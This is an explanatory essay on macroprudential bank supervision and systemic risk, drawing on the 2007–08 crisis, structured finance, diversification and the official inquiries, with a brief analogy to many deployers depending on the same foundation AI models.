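# Macroprudential supervision of banks and its lessons for AI risks shared across many companies

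## What do bank supervisors watch, and what makes a risk systemic?

Macroprudential supervision oversees the financial system as a whole, including the risks that firms share or pass to one another, while microprudential supervision oversees individual firms. In Britain, the Bank of England does both. Its Prudential Regulation Authority is responsible for the soundness of individual banks and insurers, and its Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the whole system. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, supervisors mostly checked banks one at a time, and many turned out to be exposed to the same losses.

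### Capital, leverage and liquidity

A bank with assets of 100, most of them loans to households and firms, might fund them with 95 of borrowing, largely from depositors, and 5 of capital. Capital is the part of the bank's funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. In *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer, Farag, Harland and Nixon warn against saying that banks "hold" capital, as if it were cash in a vault, because capital is a source of money that the bank has usually already lent out.

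If borrowers fail to repay 3, the assets shrink to 97, the bank still owes 95, and capital drops to 2. If they fail to repay 6, the bank has assets of 94 against debts of 95 and is insolvent. Leverage is the size of the assets relative to capital, here 20 to 1 before any losses. Regulators usually divide capital by assets instead, which gives a leverage ratio of 5%. Owners have reason to like high leverage, since a gain of 1 on the assets is a 20% return on their 5, but a 5% fall in the assets leaves them with nothing.

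Supervisors also use a ratio in which safer assets count for less. Suppose half of the bank's assets have a weight of 20% and the other half 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are then 60, and its capital ratio is 8.3% instead of 5%. The bank looks stronger, but the higher ratio is reliable only if whoever set the weights was right about which assets are safe.

Some losses are an ordinary cost of lending. In an example from a primer by Farag and colleagues, a bank lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to repay nothing, so it needs to charge a little over 5% interest to get its £100 back. Capital is for losses beyond the expected ones. These are hard to forecast, partly because, according to the primer, banks may underestimate the chance that many borrowers default at the same time.

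A solvent bank can also fail if it lacks liquidity, which is the ability to pay its debts on the day they are due. Suppose 10 of the bank's 100 in assets is cash and government bonds, and 30 of its borrowing comes from lenders who decide every morning whether to renew. If they all decline one morning, the bank pays out its 10 and must quickly sell loans to raise the other 20. If buyers will pay only 80% of what the loans are worth, it must sell 25 worth of loans, and the loss of 5 uses up all its capital, although no borrower has missed a payment. Forced selling like this becomes a fire sale when it pushes prices down, causing losses for everyone else who holds the same asset.

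Banks that trade securities also measure value at risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio is expected not to exceed with a stated probability over a stated period. A bank with a one-day VaR of 1 at 99% expects to lose no more than 1 on 99 out of 100 trading days. VaR does not measure how large the loss could be on the remaining day. It could be 1.1 or 6, and a loss of 6 would cause the bank with assets of 100 to fail.

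### How risky mortgages became top-rated securities

A bank that makes a mortgage can keep it for thirty years or sell it. In securitisation, a separate legal entity buys a large pool of loans and pays for them by selling securities to investors, who receive the borrowers' repayments. The entity usually divides the securities into ranked slices called tranches. Junior tranches pay a high return but take the first losses, so senior tranches lose money only once the junior ones are worthless.

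*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) uses two bonds to show how pooling risky assets and dividing the losses into slices can create a safer one. Each bond pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and each has a 10% chance of defaulting. The junior slice takes the first $1 of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults. The senior slice fails only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior slice has a 10% of 10%, or 1%, chance of failing.

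The safety of the senior slice depends on that "if". Let *p* be the chance that a given bond defaults and *ρ* the correlation between the two defaults, running from 0 for unrelated bonds to 1 for bonds that always default together. The senior slice then fails with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10%, that is 1% when *ρ* is 0, 2.8% when it is 0.2, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. When *ρ* is 1, slicing gives the senior investor no protection, even though each bond on its own is no riskier than when *ρ* is 0.

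Bankers can repeat this trick with the junior slices. In the two-bond case the junior slice fails 19% of the time, which few cautious investors would accept. But if a banker combines it with a junior slice from another, unrelated pair of bonds and slices the result again, the new senior slice fails only 3.6% of the time. Wall Street did this with mortgages on a huge scale. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the official US report on the crisis, bankers gathered low-rated slices, largely BBB (the lowest investment-quality grade), into new securities called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. Rating agencies, which grade the risk of debt, gave most of the resulting slices their highest grade, triple-A. They reasoned that if one mortgage security went bad, the next had only a very small chance of going bad at the same time.

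Repackaging also magnifies mistakes. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of default over five years, and assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated. They then combined the middle slices of all 40 pools and sliced the result again. The middle slice of the new security earned a triple-A rating. When they raised the bonds' default probability from 5% to 10%, that slice lost half of its expected payoff, while the senior slices of the original pools lost about 0.01% of theirs.

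The mortgages behind the real securities were mostly subprime or similar loans, made to borrowers with weak credit or thin paperwork. Lenders had little history for estimating how often such borrowers default, and the pools overlapped in where and when their loans were made. The Commission recounts that borrowers defaulted in large numbers in every region where such loans were concentrated, although sound loans in one region were supposed to offset losses in another. An index of BBB-rated subprime slices fell from above 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. In 2007 alone, Moody's, one of the three big rating agencies, downgraded 14% of the triple-A slices of CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer loans.

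Coval and colleagues also argue that even if the ratings had been right, a senior slice would tend to fail when the rest of the economy was doing badly. A large pool averages out the bad luck of individual borrowers, which leaves the risk of a slump that hits most of them. A bank that swapped its own local loans for triple-A slices might have lowered its chance of loss in an ordinary year but exposed itself to losses at the same time as every other buyer.

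### The crisis of 2007–08

When US house prices fell, the mortgage losses spread to firms around the world that had bought the securities, often with borrowed money. In June 2007 hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed. In March 2008 Bear Stearns itself, which had relied on loans it had to renew every night, needed a government-backed rescue. That September the US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that bought and guaranteed huge numbers of mortgages. It let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, then rescued the insurer AIG, which had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage securities. Lenders could not tell who was solvent, credit markets seized up, and a deep recession followed. By the time the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported, about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure.

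### One bank or the whole system

Eight years before Lehman failed, Andrew Crockett argued at a conference of banking supervisors in Basel for looking at the system as well as the individual bank. Crockett was head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution through which central banks cooperate. Crockett (2000), in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, defined the microprudential aim as limiting the likelihood that individual institutions fail, a goal he thought was best justified as protecting depositors. He defined the macroprudential aim as limiting what financial distress costs the economy, which means limiting the chance that significant portions of the system fail.

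Crockett asked his audience to think of the banks as securities in a portfolio. The microprudential supervisor gives separate and equal weight to every security, while the macroprudential supervisor cares how the whole portfolio performs. As with the two bonds, suppose each of two banks has a 1% chance of failing this year. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is one in ten thousand. If they own the same loans, it is one in a hundred. A supervisor who examines them separately will rate each bank the same in both cases.

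Crockett concluded from this that a purely microprudential supervisor would set one safety standard for all banks and accept whatever level of system-wide safety resulted. A macroprudential supervisor would first judge what probability of a crisis the country can tolerate, then set stricter requirements for banks whose failure would do more damage. Total capital in the system could be higher or lower than under a uniform rule, depending on how large the banks were and how similar their exposures were.

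He also disagreed with the maxim that a financial system is stable as long as every institution in it is sound. He thought protecting every bank was excessive, because the occasional failure of a bank does little harm and the protection gives banks less reason to be careful. It might also be insufficient, because supervisors who ignore how banks behave collectively, and how steps that are prudent for one bank can hurt all of them, may overlook the risk that matters.

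Systemic risk is the risk that a large part of a system fails together and seriously harms those outside it. It can arise through contagion, when one firm's failure spreads to others, for instance because they had lent to it. It can also arise from a common exposure, when many firms depend on the same asset, funding source or supplier. A common shock is a single event that hits every firm with that exposure, whether or not the firms deal with each other.

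Claudio Borio, an economist at the BIS, thought researchers had focused too much on contagion. In *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (2003), he accepted that the failure of a single badly run bank could spread, and named Herstatt in 1974 and Barings in 1995 among the possible cases. But he judged these minor compared with the crises in Latin America, the Nordic countries, Japan and East Asia, where many institutions shared the same exposure to the economy. The mortgage losses of 2007–08 fit his account well. The panic of September 2008 fits it less well, since the Commission attributed it partly to tangled connections among very large firms. A reasonable reading is that the common exposure had weakened many firms at once, so contagion did more damage than it could have done among healthy ones.

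Size is therefore a poor guide to what is systemic. *Implementing a macroprudential framework* (Borio, 2010) gives the example of the Great Depression, when the largest American banks did not cause the turmoil. Banks that are individually unimportant can be "systemically important as a group" if their exposures are similar enough.

### Risk over time and risk at one moment

Crockett had treated how risk grows over the years separately from how institutions share it at a given moment, and Borio turned this into the division that supervisors still use. The time dimension concerns how risk in the whole system builds up and unwinds. In a boom, asset prices rise, few borrowers default, and the usual indicators of risk are lowest just when the danger is greatest. Crockett's example was VaR. Banks typically took its inputs from recent experience or a fixed historical average, so a run of calm years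 could produce a low estimate of risk. This implies that banks should build up capital and other buffers in good times and draw on them in bad ones.

The cross-sectional dimension is how risk is distributed among institutions at one moment, through common exposures and links between firms. The remedy is to set each institution's requirements according to how much it adds to the risk of the whole system. Supervisors can track the time dimension with totals, such as credit relative to national income, but they have to compare firms with each other to find out whether those firms all own the same assets.

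These ideas predate the financial crisis. In a history of the word "macroprudential" for the BIS, Piet Clement (2010) found it in the June 1979 minutes of an international committee of bank supervisors, when officials were worried about how fast lending to developing countries was growing. A report by the same committee that November described strains in the banking system that "cannot necessarily be perceived from the perspective of an individual bank". In October 2006, eight months before the first hedge funds collapsed, Crockett's successor, Knight, reviewed what supervisors had done with the idea in *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability*. Knight (2006) reported much greater awareness and better analysis, but slower progress in adjusting the requirements on banks. He also noted that tightening standards in good times is unpopular.

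### From banks to AI models

Companies that use artificial intelligence also depend on a small number of things they did not make. A foundation model is a large AI model trained for general use, on which many products are built. Its provider is the company that develops it and makes it available, usually over the internet for a fee. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work, such as a hospital that summarises patient records with it or an insurer that sorts claims. Users are the people at the end of the chain, such as the doctor who reads the summary. Some deployers buy finished software from another company and may not know which model it uses.

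Each deployer can test its own product, much as a microprudential supervisor examines one bank, and may find that it makes few mistakes. But the deployer cannot learn from these tests how many other organisations rely on the same model, or whether their products would go wrong on the same day for the same reason. A supervisor who looked at one bank's triple-A securities in 2006 was in a similar position. The deployers of one model might therefore share a risk that none of them can see.

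## How can every bank become safer while the banking system becomes more fragile?

Securitisation let banks spread their risks, but it also exposed many of them to the same losses. Like Crockett, Persaud (2009) argued in *Macro-Prudential Regulation* that safe banks do not necessarily make a safe system. He called the assumption that they do a fallacy of composition. Banks that try to protect themselves can endanger each other through what they buy, how they sell, and how they measure risk.

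### Diversification that makes banks alike

Two hypothetical banks each have assets of 100 and capital of 6. They can hold two kinds of asset whose losses are unrelated, such as mortgages in two distant regions. Over a year, a holding of 100 in either asset has an 85% chance of losing nothing, a 10% chance of losing 10, and a 5% chance of losing 20. A bank fails if it loses more than its capital.

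Suppose first that each bank specialises in a different asset. Any loss on that asset then makes the bank fail, so each bank fails with a probability of 15%. Both fail with a probability of 15% of 15%, or 2.25%.

Now suppose the banks swap half their assets, so that each holds 50 of both kinds. If one asset loses 10 and the other nothing, each bank loses 5 and survives, whereas before the swap one of them would have failed. A bank now fails only if at least one asset loses 20 (9.75%) or both lose 10 (1%), so its chance of failure drops from 15% to 10.75%. But the banks now own identical portfolios and always fail together, so the chance that both fail rises from 2.25% to 10.75%.

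The swap doesn't change the two banks' combined losses in any outcome. When one asset loses 20 and the other loses nothing, only one specialised bank fails, and the healthy bank can take over some of the failed bank's customers. After the swap, each bank loses 10 and both fail.

Whether the swap is worth making depends on how much worse it is for banks to fail together. Suppose a lone failure does 1 unit of harm to society and a joint failure does *c* units. Specialised banks have a 25.5% chance of a lone failure and a 2.25% chance of a joint one, so the expected harm is 0.255 + 0.0225*c*. Diversified banks only fail together, with a 10.75% chance, so the expected harm is 0.1075*c*. The two are equal when *c* is 3. If *c* is higher, the swap harms society even though it makes each bank safer.

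Wagner (2010) proved a more general version of this result in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*. *How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) sets out and extends his model. There are two independent assets, each equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to *s*, and a bank fails if its assets are worth less than *d*. Specialised banks, each holding a different asset, both fail when both assets are worth less than *d*, with probability *d*²/*s*². Banks that hold half of each asset fail together when the two assets average less than *d*, with probability 2*d*²/*s*² as long as *d* is no more than half of *s*. If *d* is a tenth of *s*, full diversification cuts each bank's chance of failure from 10% to 2% but doubles the chance of a joint failure from 1% to 2%.

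The doubling comes from assuming that all values are equally likely, and in the example with capital of 6 the increase was nearly fivefold. Even without that assumption, an equal split can never make joint failure less likely. Whenever both assets do badly enough for two specialised banks to fail, their average is bad enough for two diversified banks to fail.

Wagner concluded that full diversification is undesirable when systemic crises carry extra costs, and that the best amount of diversification may be arbitrarily low. The formulas that Cadenas and colleagues derive show why partial diversification can make sense. If each bank swaps a quarter of its assets, its chance of failure drops from 10% to 2.7%, while the chance of joint failure rises from 1% to 1.3%. Swapping a second quarter makes each bank only a little safer and adds twice as much joint risk as the first.

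Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's mathematics but object that banks and regulators usually judge risk by value at risk (VaR). They add the two banks' positions together and show that, if both diversify equally, the chance of a combined loss does not change. By that measure, regulators have reason to encourage diversification. But the calculation treats the banks as if they had merged and one bank's capital could cover the other's losses. Depositors in a failed bank have no claim on another bank's capital. A regulator who used the combined figure would miss the joint failures that concerned Wagner.

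### When diversification helps the system

Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, studied the same tension in model banking systems. They gave extra weight to multiple failures because economic disruption tends to grow disproportionately as more banks fail at once. They could largely explain the expected cost to the system by how much risk the banks were exposed to and how diverse their holdings were. They suggest that regulators encourage banks to diversify differently from each other, which might also reduce the need for extra capital.

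The two banks with capital of 6 show how much the details matter.

| What the two banks hold | Each bank fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| The same single asset | 15% | 15% |
| A different single asset each | 15% | 2.25% |
| Half each of the same two assets | 10.75% | 10.75% |
| Half each of two assets, with no asset in common | 10.75% | 1.16% |
| A different asset each, sharing only the first 10 of losses | 6.5% | 2.25% |

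If both banks start with the same single asset, diversifying helps both the banks and the system. This case is common. VoxEU's *Sectoral concentration and bank performance* cites a 2004 Basel Committee study which found that concentrated lending caused nine of the 13 major banking crises of the twentieth century. Diversifying also helps both the banks and the system when the banks can find four unrelated assets and each picks a different pair. But there may not be enough unrelated assets, since a deep recession hurts most kinds of loan.

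The last row of the table uses tranches. For each asset, the banks split the first 10 of losses equally, and the original owner bears the rest. A loss of 10 on one asset costs each bank 5, and both survive. A loss of 20 on one asset costs its original owner 15 and the other bank 5, so only one fails. *Securitization and the dark side of diversification* (van Oordt, 2012) shows more generally that tranching can make each bank safer than any simple mixture of assets could, without raising systemic risk. Banks that bought senior slices of each other's mortgages before 2008 did nearly the opposite, because they shared the rare, large losses.

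The answer also depends on how much capital banks hold. With capital of 16 instead of 6, a diversified bank fails only if both assets lose 20. The swap then cuts each bank's chance of failure from 5% to 0.25%, while the chance of joint failure stays at 0.25%. Diversification can also be safer when failures spread. With capital of 6, if the failure of either bank always brought down the other, both would fail 27.75% of the time if specialised and 10.75% if diversified. The case for keeping banks different therefore assumes that the authorities can contain a single failure.

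Evidence from real banks is mixed. In *Bank Diversification and Lending Resiliency* (2021), Gelman, Goldstein and MacKinlay used changes in regulation to isolate the effect of diversification. They found that banks with more diversified assets lent more, and more steadily, including during the financial crisis. But *Back to the basics in banking?* (2010) finds that combining different financial activities in one institution does not make the banking system more stable. Diversifying a loan book may have different effects from adding new lines of business.

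### Fire sales

In these examples a bank's losses come only from its own assets, but real banks can also lose money because other banks are selling. Suppose ten banks each hold 100 worth of the same security, with debts of 95 and capital of 5, and each may hold assets worth at most 20 times its capital.

Bad news lowers the price of the security by 1%. Each bank now has assets of 99 and capital of 4, so it may hold only 80. It sells 19 and uses the money to repay debt. One bank selling 19 would hardly affect the price, but ten banks together sell 190. Suppose outside buyers will take that much only if the price drops by another 1%. Each bank loses 0.8 on the 80 it has left, its capital falls to 3.2, and it may now hold only 64. It has to sell another 15.2, and the price falls again.

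The news justified a fall of 1%, and the selling caused the rest. How much further the price falls depends largely on the discount buyers ask for. If they had asked for only 0.2%, each bank would have needed to sell about 3 in the next round instead of 15.2, and the fire sale would soon have ended.

Persaud therefore thought that regulators should ask who holds a risk as well as how large it is. An investor with long-term funding can wait for prices to recover, or buy while others are selling, but a bank that must renew its borrowing every month cannot wait. He thought Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank that failed in the crisis, might have survived with the same assets if it had borrowed for longer periods.

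Firms can harm each other in this way without lending to each other. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, give the example of hedge funds that traded shares by similar mathematical rules in the summer of 2007. When one fund sold its holdings, the prices of those shares fell and funds with similar portfolios sold as well, so contagion spread through their common exposure.

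### Risk that comes from measuring risk

The ten banks had a fixed limit of 20 times capital. When banks set their limits by value at risk (VaR), those limits move with recent prices.

Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, distinguish shocks that arrive from outside the financial system from those that people inside it generate or amplify. They call the danger from the second kind endogenous risk, and illustrate it with the Millennium Bridge in London, which began to sway violently within moments of opening in June 2000. When the bridge moved, everyone on it adjusted their balance at the same moment, which pushed it further and made them adjust again. Without this feedback, the slight sideways pushes of a thousand people walking at random should cancel out, and the chance of them all falling into step should be close to zero. In later tests, the engineers found that the movement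 grew only slightly until there were 156 people on the bridge, and rose sharply with ten more.

Danielsson and Shin argue that ordinary risk management treats a market like roulette, where bets do not affect where the ball lands. On that view, a trader can learn the odds from past results. In a crisis the market is more like poker, because the outcome depends on what the other players do.

The effect on a bank with a VaR limit can be large. Suppose a bank with capital of 5 must keep its VaR no higher than its capital. If its model estimates VaR at 5% of assets, it can hold assets of 100. After some calm years, the model estimates VaR at 4%, so the bank can borrow 25 and hold 125. Other banks with similar models also buy, which supports prices and lowers measured volatility further. VaR figures were reassuringly low in spring 2007, shortly before the crisis.

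Now the price falls by 1%, as in the fire sale above. The bank loses 1.25, leaving assets of 123.75 and capital of 3.75. If the turbulence also pushes measured VaR back up to 5%, the bank may hold only 75 in assets and must sell 48.75. A bank that had stayed at 100 would have to sell 19. The calm years led the bank to borrow more and made its limit tighten faster when they ended. Every bank with a similar model is now selling at the same time.

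The stock market crash of October 1987 shows how a rule that works for one investor can fail when many follow it. Some large investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares as prices fall in order to cap losses. Drawing on the official US inquiry, Danielsson and Shin report that funds worth about $100 billion, around 3% of the market, followed formal programmes of this kind. Share prices fell by about 10% between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October. Under their models, these investors should have sold about $12 billion of shares by then, but they had sold only about $4 billion. On Monday 19 October the remaining sellers found too few buyers, and much of the market stopped functioning. The strategy depended on being able to sell at every step down, which an investor can safely assume only if their own sales are small and other investors are not using the same strategy.

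*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) mathematically models a market in which financial institutions face a VaR limit. It assumes that the institutions are indifferent to risk, so fear cannot explain any selling. When the institutions have plenty of capital, they absorb shocks, and prices move less than the news alone would move them. As capital runs low, the limit forces the institutions to sell, and prices move much more. The paper uses illustrative numbers, so the model explains why such swings happen but does not predict their size.

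In a version of the model with two unrelated securities, their prices begin to fall together when capital is low, because the same institutions are selling both. Assets that looked independent in years of calm data can therefore fall together in a crisis. A bank that diversified based on those data would have less protection than it thought.

### Why a well-run bank cannot correct this

A careful bank knows its own assets, debts and limits, but it usually doesn't know how much of the same security its rivals own, how much they have borrowed against it, or how far the price can fall before they have to sell. Firms keep this information confidential because a competitor could profit from it. The bank can't reliably infer it from past prices either, because until the first forced sale, a market in which every holder has the same limit can look as calm as one in which the limits differ.

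Much of the harm a bank does by resembling others is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it, so better information would not be enough to prevent it. Suppose bank A holds only one asset, bank B holds only the other, and B knows what A holds. B could swap half its assets with an outside investor for some of the asset that A holds. B's own chance of failure would fall from 15% to 10.75%, but the chance that both banks fail would rise from 2.25% to 6.5%. B's owners lose their 6 of capital whether B fails alone or with A, so they have good reason to make the swap. The extra cost of a joint failure falls mostly on depositors, borrowers and taxpayers.

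Wagner (2009), in *Efficient Asset Allocations in the Banking Sector and Financial Regulation*, argues that a bank's choice of assets can also harm other banks. A bank's failure hurts other banks more when they are close to failing themselves, and the assets it holds affect whether it fails at such a time.

The same is true of fire sales. In the example with ten banks, each bank sells 19, which contributes a tenth of the further 1% price fall. That tenth costs the seller 0.08 on its remaining assets and costs the other nine banks a total of 0.72. If one bank refuses to sell, it breaks its limit and still suffers nine tenths of the fall. Selling is prudent for each bank even if its managers understand what will happen when all ten sell.

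Managers may sometimes even prefer to resemble their rivals. Goodhart and Wagner note that governments are more likely to rescue banks that fail together than a bank that fails alone, and that a manager who loses money alongside everyone else is less likely to be fired. Supervisors also make banks more alike when they promote one "best practice" in risk management, because banks that measure risk the same way will react to shocks the same way. Persaud adds that investors did not reward caution. Before the crisis, HSBC and J.P. Morgan, which came through it relatively well, had lower share prices relative to their earnings than Northern Rock, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers.

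However, some evidence suggests that banks can benefit from being different. Liu, Norden and Spargoli (2017) found that banks with more unusual activities were more profitable and less risky than others. Investors also sometimes avoid overlap when they can see it and will bear the loss themselves. Pierret, Steffen and Georg (2023), in *Silicon Valley Bank's insolvency highlights the risk of similar investors*, studied money market funds that invest in banks. They found that uninsured investors reduced their exposure to assets owned by other investors with portfolios like their own.

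If banks do not know what others hold, publishing totals for the whole market could help, because no bank wants to be caught in a fire sale it could have foreseen. If they know but others would bear most of the losses, someone has to charge them for the risk or restrict what they do. Goodhart and Wagner propose higher capital requirements for banks whose profits or share prices move closely with those of the rest of the sector. Each bank could then decide how to become less like the others. The requirements would depend on how banks rank against each other, because raw correlations rise for every bank in a crisis and would raise requirements at the worst moment. A bank cannot work out its rank from its own books, so a supervisor would have to compare them all.

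## What did official inquiries say supervisors had missed before 2008?

After the crisis, several official inquiries asked why supervisors had not noticed how many banks shared the same risks. In Britain, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised banks, examined its own record in *The Turner Review* (2009), written by its new chairman, Adair Turner. In the European Union, the eight-member de Larosière Group, led by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reported in February 2009.

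Two more inquiries reported in early 2011. *Why Did the IMF Fail to Give Clear Warning?* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO), examined how the IMF had monitored the economies of its member countries. In the United States, six of the ten members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission signed its main conclusions. Three other members, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), wrote a joint *Dissenting Statement*, and Wallison (2011) wrote a separate one under the same title.

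| Inquiry | What it examined | What it chiefly blamed |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The crisis, and British supervisors' own record | The lack of a system-wide view |
| European Union | Causes worldwide, and Europe's supervisors | Cheap credit, misjudged risk and weak supervision in combination |
| IMF | The IMF's own failure to warn | Groupthink, poor internal communication and fear of dissent |
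| US, majority | American firms and regulators | Executives and regulators who ignored warnings and left powers unused |
| US, joint dissent | The American crisis compared with Europe's | A credit bubble on both continents, and large, similar bets on housing |
| US, lone dissent | Mainly American housing policy | Government pressure to lend to riskier borrowers |

### The missing view of the whole

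Turner judged that the lack of a system-wide view was "far more important" to the origins of the crisis than any failure in supervising a particular firm. This conclusion favored the FSA, which he headed and which had supervised individual firms, but he also criticized the agency. The de Larosière Group likewise found that supervisors had concentrated on individual institutions and paid too little attention to shocks that hit many of them together.

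The FSA later said that before the crisis it had believed that markets mostly correct themselves and that a bank's managers are better placed than a regulator to judge its risks. Its staff therefore checked whether a bank had the right systems and procedures, and seldom challenged its business model. When a bank proposed someone for a key risk management job, the FSA checked for past dishonesty but left the bank to judge the candidate's technical skill.

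The usual measure of risk, value at risk (VaR), suggested that banks were safe in spring 2007. Turner later described the system at that time as "fraught with huge systemic risk". He attributed part of the error to banks often estimating VaR from only the previous 12 months of prices. A year has about 250 trading days, so a 99% VaR depends on the two or three worst days, and in a calm year even those bring only mild losses.

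Turner thought ten years of prices would probably not have been enough either, because many models assumed that price changes follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. If a price's daily changes have a standard deviation of 0.5%, then under this assumption it would drop by 5% in one day less than once in a billion trillion days. During the crisis, prices often moved by amounts that were almost impossible under this assumption.

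The models also did not account for what happens to prices when many banks sell at once, so VaR could be low and falling while systemic risk was rising. Turner therefore wanted regulators to design some of the banks' stress tests and to include in them the harm banks would do to each other by reacting to the same shock. He also doubted that any amount of past data could reveal the odds of future events in an economy, because economic history is not a random sample from a fixed set of possibilities.

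Market prices were also a poor guide to the total risk across the sector. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, so its price reflects how risky traders think the borrower is. The FSA found that these prices had been moderately good at ranking banks, and had suggested that Northern Rock was riskier than others. But the average price across large financial firms implied that risk was at a historic low. Traders could apparently tell which banks were weaker than others, but did not notice that the whole sector had become fragile.

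According to the de Larosière Group, supervisors often lacked information about how much borrowing had built up around the world, or received it too late, and in some cases had not insisted on getting it. They also did not seem to share what they knew with their counterparts abroad. The group thought that American supervisors should have spotted the decline in mortgage lending standards. European supervisors had the harder task of finding out how much of the resulting risk had reached their own banks, which often held it in separate legal entities off their balance sheets. Nobody could verify whether securitisation had spread the risk or concentrated it again somewhere less visible.

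American officials still lacked this information well into the crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission recounts that when officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, discussed the collapse of the Bear Stearns hedge funds in June 2007, they regarded the funds as "relatively unique", although many other funds had the same exposure. A month before Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's derivative contracts had created.

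### Warnings that nobody had to act on

Some people did see parts of the danger. The Bank of England analysed risks to financial stability, and Turner thought some of this work was excellent. But the Bank's main task was to control inflation, and its analysis led to no action to offset these risks. The FSA could set requirements for banks but looked at them mostly one at a time. Paul Tucker, a deputy governor of the Bank, called the problem "underlap", meaning that each authority could suppose the other was responsible for watching for system-wide risk and acting on it.

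The Commission's majority concluded that American regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it, and that where they lacked power they could have asked for more. Underlap therefore does not explain the biggest American failure. According to the majority, the Federal Reserve was the only body with the power to set prudent standards for mortgage lending, and it did not set them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversaw the big investment banks, could have required them to hold more capital and did not. The majority attributed the regulators' inaction partly to a widespread faith in self-correcting markets and partly to the financial industry's lobbying.

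Warnings from abroad had little effect either. IMF economists often wrote that credit was growing unsustainably in several countries, but the FSA noted that governments, especially those of the major rich countries, often ignored them. Turner also suspected that the IMF softened its reports because directors who represent the member governments review them. The de Larosière Group called most of the warnings "feeble anyway". Policymakers widely agreed that risks were building up, but not on how serious they were or what to do. Financial centres were competing for business, which made each country's supervisors reluctant to tighten the rules alone.

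The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office recommended that the IMF be readier to err on the side of emphasising risks. In January 2011 the IMF staff replied that this could produce routine lists of dangers and more false alarms, leading governments to pay less attention. Suppose, for example, that a crisis begins in 5 years out of every 100, and that an adviser gives a warning before 80% of crises but also in 20% of the other years. Over a century the adviser will give 4 correct warnings and 19 false ones. A finance minister who knows this record has some reason to wait before acting on a warning, even though the adviser warns before most crises.

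### The belief that risk had fallen

The warnings also contradicted the theory that spreading credit risk had made banks safer. In April 2006 the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* said that banks had passed credit risk to a broader and more diverse group of investors. It said this had "helped make the banking and overall financial system more resilient", and that the benefits might show up as fewer bank failures and steadier lending. Turner reprinted the passage as an example of the conventional wisdom of the time. He thought the confident claim that financial innovation had reduced risk worsened the failure to see that risk had grown, and that these same innovations led to the crisis.

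The IMF was well placed to find the mistake because it studied the financial systems of many countries and no bank's profits depended on its conclusions. Its Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) blamed the IMF's failure mainly on how IMF staff thought and worked. Most were macroeconomists with similar training, who believed that market discipline would keep financial firms out of serious trouble and that crises were unlikely in advanced economies. They deferred to the American and British authorities, who had more data and many well-qualified economists. They were also looking for a different kind of crisis, a sharp fall in the dollar caused by America's trade deficit.

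IMF staff also made little use of findings from other parts of the organisation. The *Global Financial Stability Report* identified some of the dangers that led to the crisis, but the teams that advised the largest financial centres did not raise them in their advice. In a survey, almost half of the respondents in the departments that deal with particular countries admitted they seldom or never used the report. Colleagues from other departments usually reviewed a document only after its authors had made up their minds. Several senior staff members told the IEO that strongly contrarian views could "ruin one's career", and many staff thought there were limits to how far they could criticise the IMF's largest shareholders.

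The IMF's staff accepted that they had failed to warn of the crisis but disputed parts of this diagnosis. They argued that "groupthink" describes the failure as much as it explains it. They said they had considered contrarian views but wrongly judged them weaker than the much larger body of opposing evidence. They also doubted that hiring more financial experts with more varied backgrounds would have helped, since most such experts had missed the crisis too. The few people whom the IEO credited with foresight were themselves macroeconomists with doctorates from American or British universities.

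The IEO and IMF staff also disagreed about data. The IEO did not think missing data was a core reason for the failure. It said staff had ignored or misread figures they already had on credit growth and household debt, and that a lack of data had not stopped them from praising securitisation. In April 2008 they estimated the financial sector's losses without any new access to data. The staff answered that they had lacked information about individual banks, the links between them, and their off-balance-sheet risks. Such data could have shown whether securitisation was dispersing or concentrating risk. They added that national supervisors had resisted sharing what they knew about the most important banks.

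The IMF did not need more data to see that credit was growing dangerously fast, or to avoid claiming that risk was well spread when it could not check. But it could not find out which institutions would bear the losses without figures that only banks and their supervisors had. The April 2008 estimate is weak evidence against this, because by then mortgage defaults and falling prices had revealed much about the size of the losses, and an estimate of total losses does not show who will bear them.

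### The American dissents

The four dissenting members of the American commission did not think weak regulation explained the crisis. Hennessey and colleagues pointed out that large financial firms had failed in Britain, Germany, Iceland and Spain, under different rules that were often stricter than the American ones. Within the United States, the lightly regulated investment banks got into trouble, but so did Wachovia, a large bank under three federal regulators. They listed ten essential causes, starting with a credit bubble in America and Europe. Cheap capital from abroad and a growing appetite for risk had fed the bubble. Many large firms had then made the same bet on housing with borrowed money.

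They compared contagion to flu and a common shock to food poisoning. The first diner to fall ill is a clue to what the others may also have eaten, not a source of infection. Trouble at the Bear Stearns hedge funds in June 2007 could have been such a clue if officials had asked who else owned similar securities.

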